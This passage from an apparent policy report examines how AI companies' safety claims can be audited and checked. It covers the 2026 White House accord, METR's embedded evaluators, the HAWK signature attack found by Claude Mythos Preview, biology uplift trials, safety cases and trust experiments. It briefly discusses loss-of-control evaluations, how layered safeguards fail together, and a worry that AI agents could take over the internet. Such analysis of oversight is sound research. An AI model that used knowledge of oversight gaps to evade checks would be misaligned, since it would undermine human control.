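| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety team | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 |
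| Outside auditor | Hire one | December 31, 2026 |
| Technical safety controls | Announce a plan and timetable | December 31, 2026 |
| Technical safety controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | January 31, 2027 |
| Board oversight | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

Three of these layers are inside the company. The outside auditor must be in place by the end of December, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could comply by signing a contract on December 31 and receive the first audit in 2028.

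The order of the deadlines is also strange, because the companies have an extra month to adopt the standards their auditors will check them against. These standards are internal, so six companies could pass their audits by meeting six different standards. Each company will also choose and pay its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did when their auditors reported false pollution readings.

The commitments include no penalty for missing a deadline or failing an audit. They also include no duty to publish what an auditor finds, so an outsider might learn only that an auditor exists. Because they don't let one company inspect another, it is hard to see how the signatories could police each other as Trump expects. A company could make its promises enforceable by writing them into its safety framework, because it could then face a fine under California's SB 53 for breaking them.

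It isn't clear whether an evaluator such as METR would count as an auditor. Anthropic says it pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", but the December deadlines call for an external auditor. METR's staff study whether models could escape control, and they don't normally certify that a company has kept its rules. If evaluators count, Anthropic may have met its deadline in October. Otherwise, it may turn to an accounting or consulting firm, which would know more than METR about auditing but less about AI.

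### Stronger proposals

In June 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory testing of frontier models, backed by a power to block their release. His September proposal is much more modest and needs no new law. Each company would give continuing access to embedded outsiders, who would verify that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The most important difference is that a bank supervisor works for an authority that can fine the bank or restrict its business, while METR's team has no such authority behind it. The two proposals would work better together, because an official with the power to block a model would need someone inside the company to find out when to use that power.

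Brundage and colleagues published their four-level auditing scheme in January 2026, months before METR's team moved into Anthropic's offices and the White House announced its accord. At the lowest level, auditors assess particular systems over a limited time and accept much of what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommended this level as a starting point for all frontier developers and the next one up as a near-term goal for the most advanced. METR's October review, which relied on a single company document, would be near the bottom of this scale. METR's embedded team has a better chance of catching a false claim because it can check the company's statements against its internal systems. The accord doesn't specify a level, so an auditor who only interviewed managers would satisfy it.

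| Arrangement | Who selects the checker? | Who pays? | What access? | What is published? | Who can act on a bad result? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, with free model use and office space from Anthropic | Internal tools and systems | METR's conclusions, with redactions | Anthropic |
| Apollo Research | The developer | Philanthropies, at least at the start | Unreleased models, by invitation | Mostly summaries in system cards, and some research papers | The developer |
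| AI Security Institute | The British government, if the developer agrees | British taxpayers | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | Many results and some incident reports | The developer |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The US government, if the developer agrees | US taxpayers | Unreleased models by agreement, and any downloadable model | Some results | The developer |
| White House accord | Each company | Each company | Not specified | Nothing required | The company and its board |
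| Brundage and colleagues' scheme | Preferably not the company | Preferably not the company | Rises with the level of assurance | What the auditor checked, what the company withheld, and how sure the auditor is | Those who rely on the audit, with a separate body to discipline auditors |

In every arrangement now in use, the developer decides what to do about a bad result. Europe offers a way around this because the European Commission can restrict or recall a model. METR already advises the Commission's AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. If METR reported a finding that Anthropic was free to ignore, that finding could still give the Commission grounds to open its own evaluation, provided it had not been redacted.

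## Which ways of presenting evaluation evidence can a sceptic check?

A sceptic can fully check a result only by repeating the test without the company's help. Few tests of whether a model is dangerous allow this, so readers usually have to trust an outside tester, the people who ran an experiment, or the company itself. The methods that require the least trust also tend to address the narrowest questions.

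### Results anyone can verify

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published an attack that Claude Mythos Preview had found on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a computer confirm that a message or website comes from its supposed source. The signer creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. HAWK's designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

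Anyone who can work out a secret key from its public key can forge signatures. HAWK is designed to prevent this by disguising a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Two cryptographers, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make the key much easier to recover, but they had not shown whether an attacker could find one. Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), this took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs, and the researcher supervising the model was not an expert on lattices.

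Anthropic also released a program that carries out the attack on HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a target. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the program should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The program recovers a working key, uses it to sign a message and checks the signature with the reference software. A sceptic can test the attack without trusting Anthropic by generating a new HAWK-256 key, running the program and seeing whether the forged signature passes the check.

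HAWK's designers, who had known of the attack since June, withdrew the scheme the day after the attack was published. Doubling the key size would have restored its security but made it too inefficient to compete. The designers had strong reason to defend their work, so their withdrawal is good evidence that the attack works, even for readers who can't run the program.

The demonstration covers only the small version. For the two versions meant for real use, the estimated number of operations needed for an attack fell from 2<sup>150</sup> to 2<sup>108</sup> and from 2<sup>288</sup> to 2<sup>182</sup>. Both reduced numbers are still far too large to carry out, so these figures come from calculation.

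Running the program also can't show how Anthropic got it, since a human expert could have written the same code. Readers have only Anthropic's word that Claude worked mostly alone. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, saying that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. The article adds that a human reached similar results later that week. A sceptic can therefore be sure that HAWK was weaker than its designers thought, but less sure how far Claude surpassed human experts.

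Anthropic announced a second result that day, and it is much harder to check. Mythos Preview sped up an attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack requires the victim to encrypt about 2<sup>105</sup> messages of the attacker's choosing, so nobody can run it. Anthropic's code runs a complete attack only on a miniature cipher and measures parts of the attack on the larger one. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct.

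Cryptography Engineering (2026), the blog of the cryptographer Matthew Green, makes the same contrast between the HAWK attack, which anyone can run, and the AES speed-up, which rests on an analysis on paper and might shrink once someone works out every detail. Computer-checked proofs can help with results like the AES speed-up, but Green notes that experts still have to check that the statement proved is the one that matters.

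### Replication by a rival or a government

When readers can't repeat a test themselves, someone whose interests differ from the company's may be able to. Rerunning the company's test on the same version of the model can expose an invented score or a careless mistake, but it can't show whether the test measures the right thing.

Rerunning a test with one part changed can also reveal something the company's version missed. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it reported that o3 and the older o1 had both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti explain in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) that OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended a harder version that requires every correct answer. When SecureBio retested the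 models that way, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, an improvement that OpenAI's report did not show.

A similar result from a rival's model can provide a different kind of confirmation. According to a summary of the HAWK discussion on NIST's public forum by the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), part of a firm that sells cryptographic security services, a researcher there used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to find a weaker attack on HAWK by a different mathematical route. The researcher disclosed it in a draft dated July 17. This second attack makes it more plausible that AI models can do such work, which running Anthropic's program could not show.

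When a company cites an outside test, readers should look for the tester's own report, because the company chooses which results to quote and how. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, but leaves out the institute's caveat that nobody was defending the simulated company network.

### Uplift trials

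An uplift trial can show whether people do better with a model than without it, which a test of the model alone cannot show. The control group shows how many people would have succeeded without the model. Random assignment prevents the researchers from giving the model to the most able participants.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All the participants could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The participants worked without human guidance on five tasks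 that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to make was harmless.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any individual task was statistically significant. The closest was cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur about 6% of the time, just above the usual cut-off of 5%.

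AI may still have helped despite this result. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further on average, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

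Participants in the laboratory trial could use Claude Opus 4, the model that raised scores 2.5-fold in Anthropic's bioweapons planning trial. The two trials differed in many ways, but the smaller estimate from the laboratory supports the suspicion that tests based on written plans overstate how much a model helps in practice. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because technique is easier to learn by watching.

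A sceptic can check much of how the team ran the trial. The team registered its main measure before the trial began and its statistical plan before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI. An independent statistician assigned people to groups using NIST's public random numbers from times chosen in advance, so nobody could repeat the draw until it gave the groups they wanted. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

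Some doubts remain. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. It had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, although Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over the design. The team also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The models are now more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence of what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

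### Thresholds and predictions fixed in advance

A company that sees its test results before deciding what counts as dangerous can find a reason to call its model safe. To prevent this, the company can write down beforehand which results would change its decision, and publish the document or give it to an outsider. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example with five conditions, such as outscoring human experts on two benchmarks or raising novices' success by 30 percentage points. If the model met three of the five, the company would have to put it in a higher risk tier.

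None of the three company reports from spring 2025 that Reed and colleagues examined stated such conditions concretely.

Thresholds set in advance don't have to be rigid. Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success after their trial ended, but before the analysts knew who had used AI. They disclosed the change, so readers can judge it. A fixed threshold may still be too high or too low, and a company may already know from private tests that its model will stay below it.

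Predictions let readers check a forecaster's judgement as well as its honesty. Before the biology trial, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of participants would complete the central tasks without AI and 27% with it. The second forecast was far too high, which shows that experts can overestimate a danger even when they have no model to sell. Even allowing for chance, the true rate with AI was probably below 13%.

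Forecasters often use the Brier score to grade predictions about yes-or-no events. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the predicted probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies each predict whether ten new models will cross a danger threshold, and three of the models do.

| Company | Prediction for each model | Brier score |
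| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarmist | 90% | 0.57 |
| Complacent | 5% | 0.27 |
| Accurate on average | 30% | 0.21 |

Exaggeration and false reassurance both worsen a company's prediction score, so a good record is some reason to believe its next prediction. But ten predictions are too few to separate skill from luck, and nobody can build a record of predicting catastrophes that happen once or never. Many warnings are also too vague to score. For example, Amodei's fear that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet would not be proved wrong if nothing happened.

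### Reporting standards

STREAM is a checklist for company reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, the design and scoring of the test, elicitation, the results, the comparison with humans, and the conclusions. For example, a report should include the number of runs, the margin of error, and how long staff had to consider the results before the model's release.

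A checklist makes omissions easier to see. Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and seven were met by none. No report gave an example question or a full account of elicitation. All three graders had helped to write STREAM, but they gave reasons for their grades and invited the companies to object.

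The lack of human scores in Google's report made a large difference. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the rest. (On one test the humans had answered a harder version, which flatters the model.)

STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a company could score well with a thorough account of a bad test. It also has no criterion for conflicts of interest, but Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which researchers state the assumptions behind a score. For instance, two models with the same average can get different ability ratings if the method weights some questions more than others.

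A company can complete any checklist and still lie, but if its report includes the model version, prompts and number of runs, a whistleblower or a second tester has specific claims to contradict.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and oil rigs. McCaslin and colleagues praise safety cases for linking each piece of evidence to a claim, and the claims to a conclusion.

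A simple safety case might argue that a model can't help a novice break into a company network. It would need at least four claims:

1. The test covers the attacks that a novice would try.
2. The testers brought out the model's full ability.
3. The model failed the test.
4. The version on sale is no more capable than the one tested.

Company reports often present evidence mainly for the third claim. Setting out all four lets a sceptic see where to object and how doubts about each claim combine. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 66% (0.9<sup>4</sup>).

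Safeguards that back each other up can be weaker together than their separate test results suggest. If an attacker has to get past three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three fail together in one attempt in a thousand. That could rise to as many as one in ten if the same trick defeats all three. A sceptic should therefore ask whether a company has tested its safeguards together.

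Safety cases depend heavily on the author's judgement, and a long one can seem stronger than it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had already assumed the plane was safe. An AI company that has already chosen a release date could make the same mistake. An outside reviewer can look for missing claims, as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports, but most readers would have to rely on that reviewer.

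### From "10,000 flaws" to a claim that readers can check

Suppose a company announces that its model found 10,000 flaws (an invented figure) in widely used software. Readers can't tell how many are real, how many are serious, or whether older tools would have found them too.

The company first finalizes its list, so that it can't drop weak entries later. An outsider then uses a public source of random numbers to choose 200 entries, and independent experts try to reproduce each one. They confirm 180, or 90%. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. A range of roughly two standard errors either way is 86% to 94%, and a method that works better for shares near 100% gives 85% to 93%. The company can now say that about 9,000 of the listed flaws are real.

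The experts also rate how serious each flaw is, and run existing tools on the same code with the same budget.

| Type of flaw | Found in the sample of 200 | Estimate for all 10,000 | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 180 | 9,000 | 8,500 to 9,300 |
| Real, and missed by existing tools | 120 | 6,000 | 5,300 to 6,700 |
| Severe | 36 | 1,800 | 1,300 to 2,400 |
| Severe, and missed by existing tools | 24 | 1,200 | 800 to 1,700 |

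The last row, with 1,200 flaws, is the best measure of what the model adds, and it is about an eighth of the headline number. If the search cost $500,000, each of those flaws cost about $420 to find. If an expert check costs $500, checking the whole list would cost another $5 million and raise the cost per flaw to about $4,600.

Anthropic's real figures come fairly close to this standard but lack the random sample. By November 2, 2026, according to Anthropic, its models had reported 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2%. That is more than in May, when Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reported 1,900 reviews of 23,019 possible flaws. But the firms still review the most severe-looking flaws first, so the 94.2% may not apply to the 31,590 they haven't reviewed.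 They could find out by checking a random 200 of those, which would add about 3% to the work they have already done.

The extra reviews showed that the early sample had made the model's judgement of severity look better than it was. The 89% agreement on severity that Anthropic reported in April came from only 198 reviews. By late May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating.

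Patches by software maintainers provide a further check, because maintainers have little reason to spend time fixing flaws that don't matter. They had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws by November. That number will be lower than the number of real flaws, since many maintainers are overloaded and some have asked Anthropic to slow down.

### Details that would help an attacker

The evidence that would best convince a sceptic is sometimes the most dangerous to publish. A working exploit proves that a model can break into a program, but anyone who has the exploit can break in too. Anthropic could release its HAWK attack because nobody was using HAWK. It acknowledges that deciding whether to publish an attack on a cipher in everyday use would be much harder.

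For software, delaying publication often solves the problem. Researchers normally wait 90 days after finding a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch, before they publish the details. Until then, readers have little evidence to check. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* objected in May that Anthropic was withholding details and just saying "trust us". Delay works less well for biology, because no patch can make a method for producing a dangerous virus harmless.

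The hashes that Anthropic publishes for its reports partly answer the objection. A hash is a short code computed from a report's text, and it changes if even one letter does. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can recompute its hash to check that the text hasn't changed. Until then, a sceptic can't judge the report's quality from the hash. The dates also come from Anthropic's own records, so a sceptic who wants to verify them needs an earlier copy of the list of hashes.

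Sometimes a company can prove an ability without revealing its method. An outsider could create a HAWK-256 key pair, keep the private key secret and ask the company to forge a signature on a message of the outsider's choice. A correct forgery would prove that the company had an attack. To test hacking more generally, an outsider could build a new practice network and watch the model attack it. Such tests work only where success is quick to recognise and the target is harmless, which rules out most biological threats.

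For everything else, the usual proposal is to show the full evidence to vetted reviewers and give the public a summary. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. Under STREAM, a company that leaves out a sensitive detail should show it to an independent body, such as the AI Security Institute, and publish that body's statement in its report. A useful summary would list the kinds of evidence withheld, the reason for each omission, who saw that evidence, and whether any reviewer disagreed with the company.

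With confidential review, the reader has to trust the reviewers instead of the company, and the reviewers can't show the evidence for their conclusions either. A sceptic has more reason to accept a finding if the reviewers include someone who has publicly criticised the company, or a government that gains nothing from its success. But few people have both the expertise and the security clearance to review the most sensitive biology, and many of them already work with AI companies.

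Companies can also use security as an excuse to hide commercial secrets or embarrassing results. Anthropic was open about its commercial reasons when it redacted METR's November assessment, but readers still could not see the redacted evidence. If companies had to label each omission as "security" or "commercial", reviewers could at least dispute the label.

Much of what a sceptic needs isn't dangerous to publish. Hong and colleagues published their tasks, success criteria, results and funders after an advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security had assessed the risks. A company can reveal its thresholds, number of runs, margins of error and how it chose its sample without helping anyone make a weapon. Even a single test question, with the sensitive parts blacked out, would show readers whether a "bioweapons knowledge" test measures textbook knowledge or practical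 judgement.

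## Do audits, labels and candour about uncertainty change what people believe?

People can reject sound evidence and accept weak evidence, so a careless audit may persuade more people than a thorough one. Researchers have tested several ways of presenting evidence, but most of their experiments measured only whether trust went up. Trust can be misplaced, as Onora O'Neill stressed. If a label makes people trust a careless audit as much as a thorough one, it raises trust without helping anyone decide whom to believe. To find out whether people place their trust well, researchers have to show them something that deserves trust and something that doesn't, and see whether they can tell the difference.

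The experiments on labels and on warnings of catastrophe concern AI. Those on uncertainty concern official and medical statistics, and those on funding come from medicine, so applying either to AI tests takes some guesswork.

### Labels on AI products

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 Swiss adults. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations, and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. They then read about a Swiss label for digital services that pass an outside audit against 35 criteria, and rated the same two systems again as if both had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones.

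The study had no control group. People gave both ratings in one 15-minute survey, with an explanation of the label in between, so some may have raised their scores because they guessed what the researchers expected. In separate interviews with 12 people, some worried that the label could produce "blind trust", since it doesn't show how often the AI is right.

Later experiments, reported in *Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), compared separate groups. Everyone read about an invented AI system that screens job applications, but only some saw a label for trustworthy AI. Among 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages, the label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale. In a second sample of 232, a plain label raised it by 2.06 points, and one that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised it by 2.63. The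 effect was only about 0.8 points in the largest and most representative sample, 846 people, nearly all in the UK. Even some of that effect may come from lower trust in a system described as unlabelled, because the comparison group read that it "has not received a certification label".

The label also lowered trust in systems without one. That is useful if those systems failed an audit, but some may belong to small companies that never applied.

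*In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust in AI systems, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. One proposed explanation is a "trust tipping point", which researchers describe in two ways. According to *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), labels help moderately trustworthy systems most and do little for systems at either extreme. According to *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), labels help until a system is trustworthy enough and then stop helping. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, so labels may do little for these companies if the first account is right, but if the second is right, these companies could gain the most.

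None of these studies tested whether people could tell a good label from an empty one. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) comes closest, because it used empty labels. Pfeuffer showed 100 people in Germany and Austria invented smart fridges and voice assistants, most with a red, yellow or green light for trustworthiness. Participants read that the lights reflected seven European criteria, but Pfeuffer had assigned them at random. Trust and willingness to use the product still rose steadily from red to green. Participants had no reason to suspect the labels, but the result shows that a label can affect trust without an audit, as long as people believe there was one.

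A label's effect may reverse when the product disappoints. According to the AI vendor OwnYourAI's summary of a 2026 experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues, an unreliable AI system lost more trust if it had a certificate, because people had expected more of it. That correction is healthy for a product people use every day. It would rarely happen with a certificate that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, because users would see no sign of a mistake until someone tried to make one with the model.

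### Helping people choose between good and bad systems

The clearest evidence on whether people trust the right AI systems comes from a simulated market. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave people tasks such as deciding whether a hotel review was fake. In each round, participants could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. Some participants knew nothing about the different systems, while others saw each system's accuracy score. One group also saw a score for each system's data quality, which showed how well the system would cope with new cases.

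People who saw the accuracy scores were much better at avoiding the poor systems, but they didn't hand over more decisions to AI overall. The scores improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. A survey measuring only how much people rely on AI would not have detected this benefit.

Participants who saw both scores avoided the poor systems but still handed only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They earned about 20% less than they could have by always delegating. The scores came from the researchers, so participants didn't have to wonder whether a company had inflated them, a doubt that is central to the dispute over AI companies' own tests.

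### Stating uncertainty

A company that admits its results are uncertain might seem honest or incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this with official statistics in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In one, people read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across this and two other topics, trust in the number averaged 4.52 out of 7 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence.

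Van der Bles and colleagues then pooled all four experiments and expressed the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

| How the text stated uncertainty | Effect on trust in the number | Effect on trust in the source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A vague sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a range changed trust in the source so little that the difference could be due to chance. In another test, with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, a range around the unemployment rate made the figure seem less certain but didn't measurably lower trust in it or in the statisticians. Results were similar for contested topics. People who disliked immigration trusted immigration statistics less to begin with, but reacted to the uncertainty much as everyone else did.

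*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some also saw the range, 10% to 34%. Again, the range did not reduce trust in the source. A second experiment with 2,309 people found that ranges also did little harm to trust in projections of future deaths, which is encouraging for anyone who has to forecast the dangers of AI.

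These averages may hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews older studies in which 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

Van der Bles and colleagues also found that halving or doubling the width of the range barely changed how uncertain people thought the unemployment figure was. That is a problem for AI tests, because the width can decide what a result means. In Anthropic's bioweapons planning trial, for example, the range ran from well within the company's limit to well beyond it. A reader who saw this range might go on trusting Anthropic without realising that the trial hadn't settled whether the limit was exceeded. A report could prevent this by saying so plainly.

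It is also uncertain whether a distrusted company would get the same response as a statistics office. The BBC readers rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.3 out of 7 on average. People who already distrust a company may take a wide range as an excuse.

### Saying who paid

Medical researchers have tested whether readers trust a study less when they learn that a company paid for it. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published an experiment in which 269 American physicians read summaries of invented drug trials. The summaries differed in the rigour of the trial and in the funder listed, which was a drug company, the government's National Institutes of Health, or none.

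The physicians could tell good trials from bad ones. Their odds of being more willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a rigorous trial as after a middling one. But those odds were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the government had. Company funding reduced their willingness to prescribe whether the trial was strong or weak.

That discount has some basis. *Adoption of the voluntary conflict of interest statement on PubMed* cites a systematic review which found that industry-funded studies favour their sponsors more often than other studies. One possible reason is selective publication, which readers can't detect from a summary of a trial, even if the trial was rigorous.

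Two later experiments found less effect. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosing either one greatly affects doctors' confidence in a study's conclusions. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* found that disclosing industry funding made no difference to how Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of an invented antipsychotic drug. They were more critical of the trial when the drug appeared to work, regardless of who had funded it.

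So disclosure doesn't reliably make even trained readers more sceptical, and most people who hear about an AI test lack that training. They would also find it harder to know which way to adjust for the company's interests, because an AI company, unlike a drug company, may gain from either an alarming result or a reassuring one.

### Warnings of catastrophe and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, while a control group read none.

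The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result of borderline statistical significance, but the third and largest experiment found no such drop. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

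This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers, at least just after reading a few headlines. It is weaker evidence about legislatures and newspapers, which do have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether warnings shift funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that attention to present harms in public and political debate has not fallen, and has in some cases grown, alongside talk of extinction. But that attention might have grown faster without the competition.

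### Hearing from experts and asking questions

Survey experiments measure people's reactions to a paragraph or a picture. Citizens' juries and deliberative polls give ordinary people hours or days to hear experts, question them and talk among themselves, so their results come closer to showing what people would think if they looked into a subject.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, 2021) reports on two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors chose between AI systems that explained their decisions and more accurate ones that didn't. For medical uses they mostly preferred accuracy. For uses such as hiring, they gave explanations at least as much weight as accuracy. So people who have time to think don't always insist on understanding how a system works if they have evidence that it works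 well. But the jurors took the accuracy figures as given, while the dispute over dangerous-capability evaluations is about whether to believe the results.

In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. They discussed questions such as how a chatbot should use past conversations, so the forum is weak evidence of how people would judge a test of an AI's hacking ability. Meta also had a stake in the subject. But whoever pays for such an event, the organisers choose the experts and write the briefing papers, and sceptics who didn't attend have to trust that they did so fairly.

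### An experiment on dangerous-capability results

None of the studies described here tested whether people believe the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation when they are shown it. Evidence about fridges, unemployment figures and antipsychotic drugs can only suggest how they would respond.

A direct test could use a one-page account of an invented hacking evaluation and vary three things at random:

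- **The conclusion.** The model either can or can't break into a company network.
- **The quality of the test.** In the strong version, the testers give the model good tools, run it many times and fix the threshold in advance. In the weak version, they run it once without tools and choose the threshold afterwards.
- **The auditor's part.** Readers see no audit, a plain seal of approval, or a short statement of what the auditor confirmed and what it couldn't check.

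Readers would then rate from 0 to 100 how much weight the result deserves, and say whether they would support a rule requiring safeguards based on it. The invented answers below show why the average alone would mislead.

| What readers see | Strong test | Weak test | Average | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No audit | 50 | 45 | 47.5 | 5 |
| Plain seal | 60 | 55 | 57.5 | 5 |
| Auditor's statement | 60 | 35 | 47.5 | 25 |

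In this example, the seal raises trust by ten points but leaves people no better at telling the tests apart. The statement doesn't raise average trust at all, yet it is far more useful, because people now believe the strong test and doubt the weak one. The number to look for is the change in the gap:

(strong − weak, with the audit) − (strong − weak, without it)

This is 0 for the seal and 20 for the statement. The three variations make 12 versions of the page. Showing each version to 1,000 readers would take 12,000 people, slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. The experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about an eighth of a standard deviation in the gap.

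A second version could vary only who ran the test, with a known critic of the company as one of the testers. Researchers could also send the page to state legislators and their staff, who are more likely than the public to act on such a result. Far fewer of them would answer, so that version could detect only large effects.

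## Can regulation be justified when the tests are not trusted?

A government that distrusts test scores can instead make companies disclose what they know and report accidents, regulate every model above a certain size, make companies pay for the damage they cause, or restrict the technology until its makers show that it is safe. These approaches avoid some of the arguments about testing, though most of them still depend on someone's estimate of the danger.

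### Rules that need no score

Disclosure duties require the least agreement, because a government can want to know what a developer has found about a model without believing the model is dangerous. The California and New York laws consist mostly of such duties. The weakness of these duties is that the company writes the disclosure.

Rules based on computing power are harder to dispute because nobody has to agree on what a model can do. A developer can estimate in advance the number of operations needed to train a language model, which is roughly 6 × the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) × the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the European threshold and below California's.

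But computing power is a rough guide to danger, and it becomes a less reliable one as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>25</sup> in a little over three years. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover.

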